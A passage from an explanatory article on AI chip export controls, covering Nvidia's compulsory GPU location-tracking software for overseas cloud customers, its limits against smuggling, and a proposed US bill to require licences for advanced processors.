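Nvidia then made its tracking software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen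 Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software would verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

This is a bigger concession than the one in Foster's account of a private conversation, though Nvidia has still conceded nothing about remote shutdown. In its 2025 statement against kill switches, Nvidia accepted optional, user-controlled software. A foreign neocloud can still inspect Fleet Intelligence, but it must now use the software to remain a customer. Nvidia evidently believes that these customers will tolerate tracking, at least when the alternative is losing access to its chips.

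At the end of November, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia was expected to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 alone, and 100,000 is less than 2 per cent of that. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no specific penalties for customers who fail to comply.

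Customers who intend to smuggle chips can also disconnect them. A chip that stops reporting is then useful evidence, but chips also stop reporting when they break down. The site visits matter because a smuggler could otherwise pass off some missing chips as broken. The June text allows for breakdowns by giving owners reasonable time to repair a mechanism before a failed check has to be reported to the government.

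### Foster's plan for licences

Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. If "connecting" means only joining an outside network, an owner could avoid the check by keeping a cluster isolated. If processors had to check their licences at start-up, as Foster proposed in 2025, they would have a kill switch.

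A licence would stop missing chips from working once it expired, which tracking cannot do. Suppose the $510 million of equipment in the prosecutors' case had been 17,000 chips, each costing $30,000 and performing like an H100. In 90 days they could do about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Officials might learn from a location check within days that the chips had gone, but the chips could keep working for years. If they needed a new licence every 18 days and had no spare licences, they could do at most about 10^25 FLOP before they stopped.

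Requiring a licence for the chip to run would give smugglers a much stronger reason to attack it than a location check does. Under the Chip Security Act, a smuggler who defeats the location check only hides where the chip is, because the chip works either way. A chip that needed a licence would be almost worthless to a smuggler who couldn't break the lock. An estimate of what it costs to fake a chip's location would therefore be a poor guide to how well a licence would resist attack.

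Foster would also have to persuade Congress to reverse the kill-switch clause, and perhaps the exclusion of chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act could make his scheme easier to run, since the June text allows the Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and a licensing office would need much the same list. But a bill to add licences a year or so after a tracking law would strengthen China's suspicion that tracking leads to licensing.
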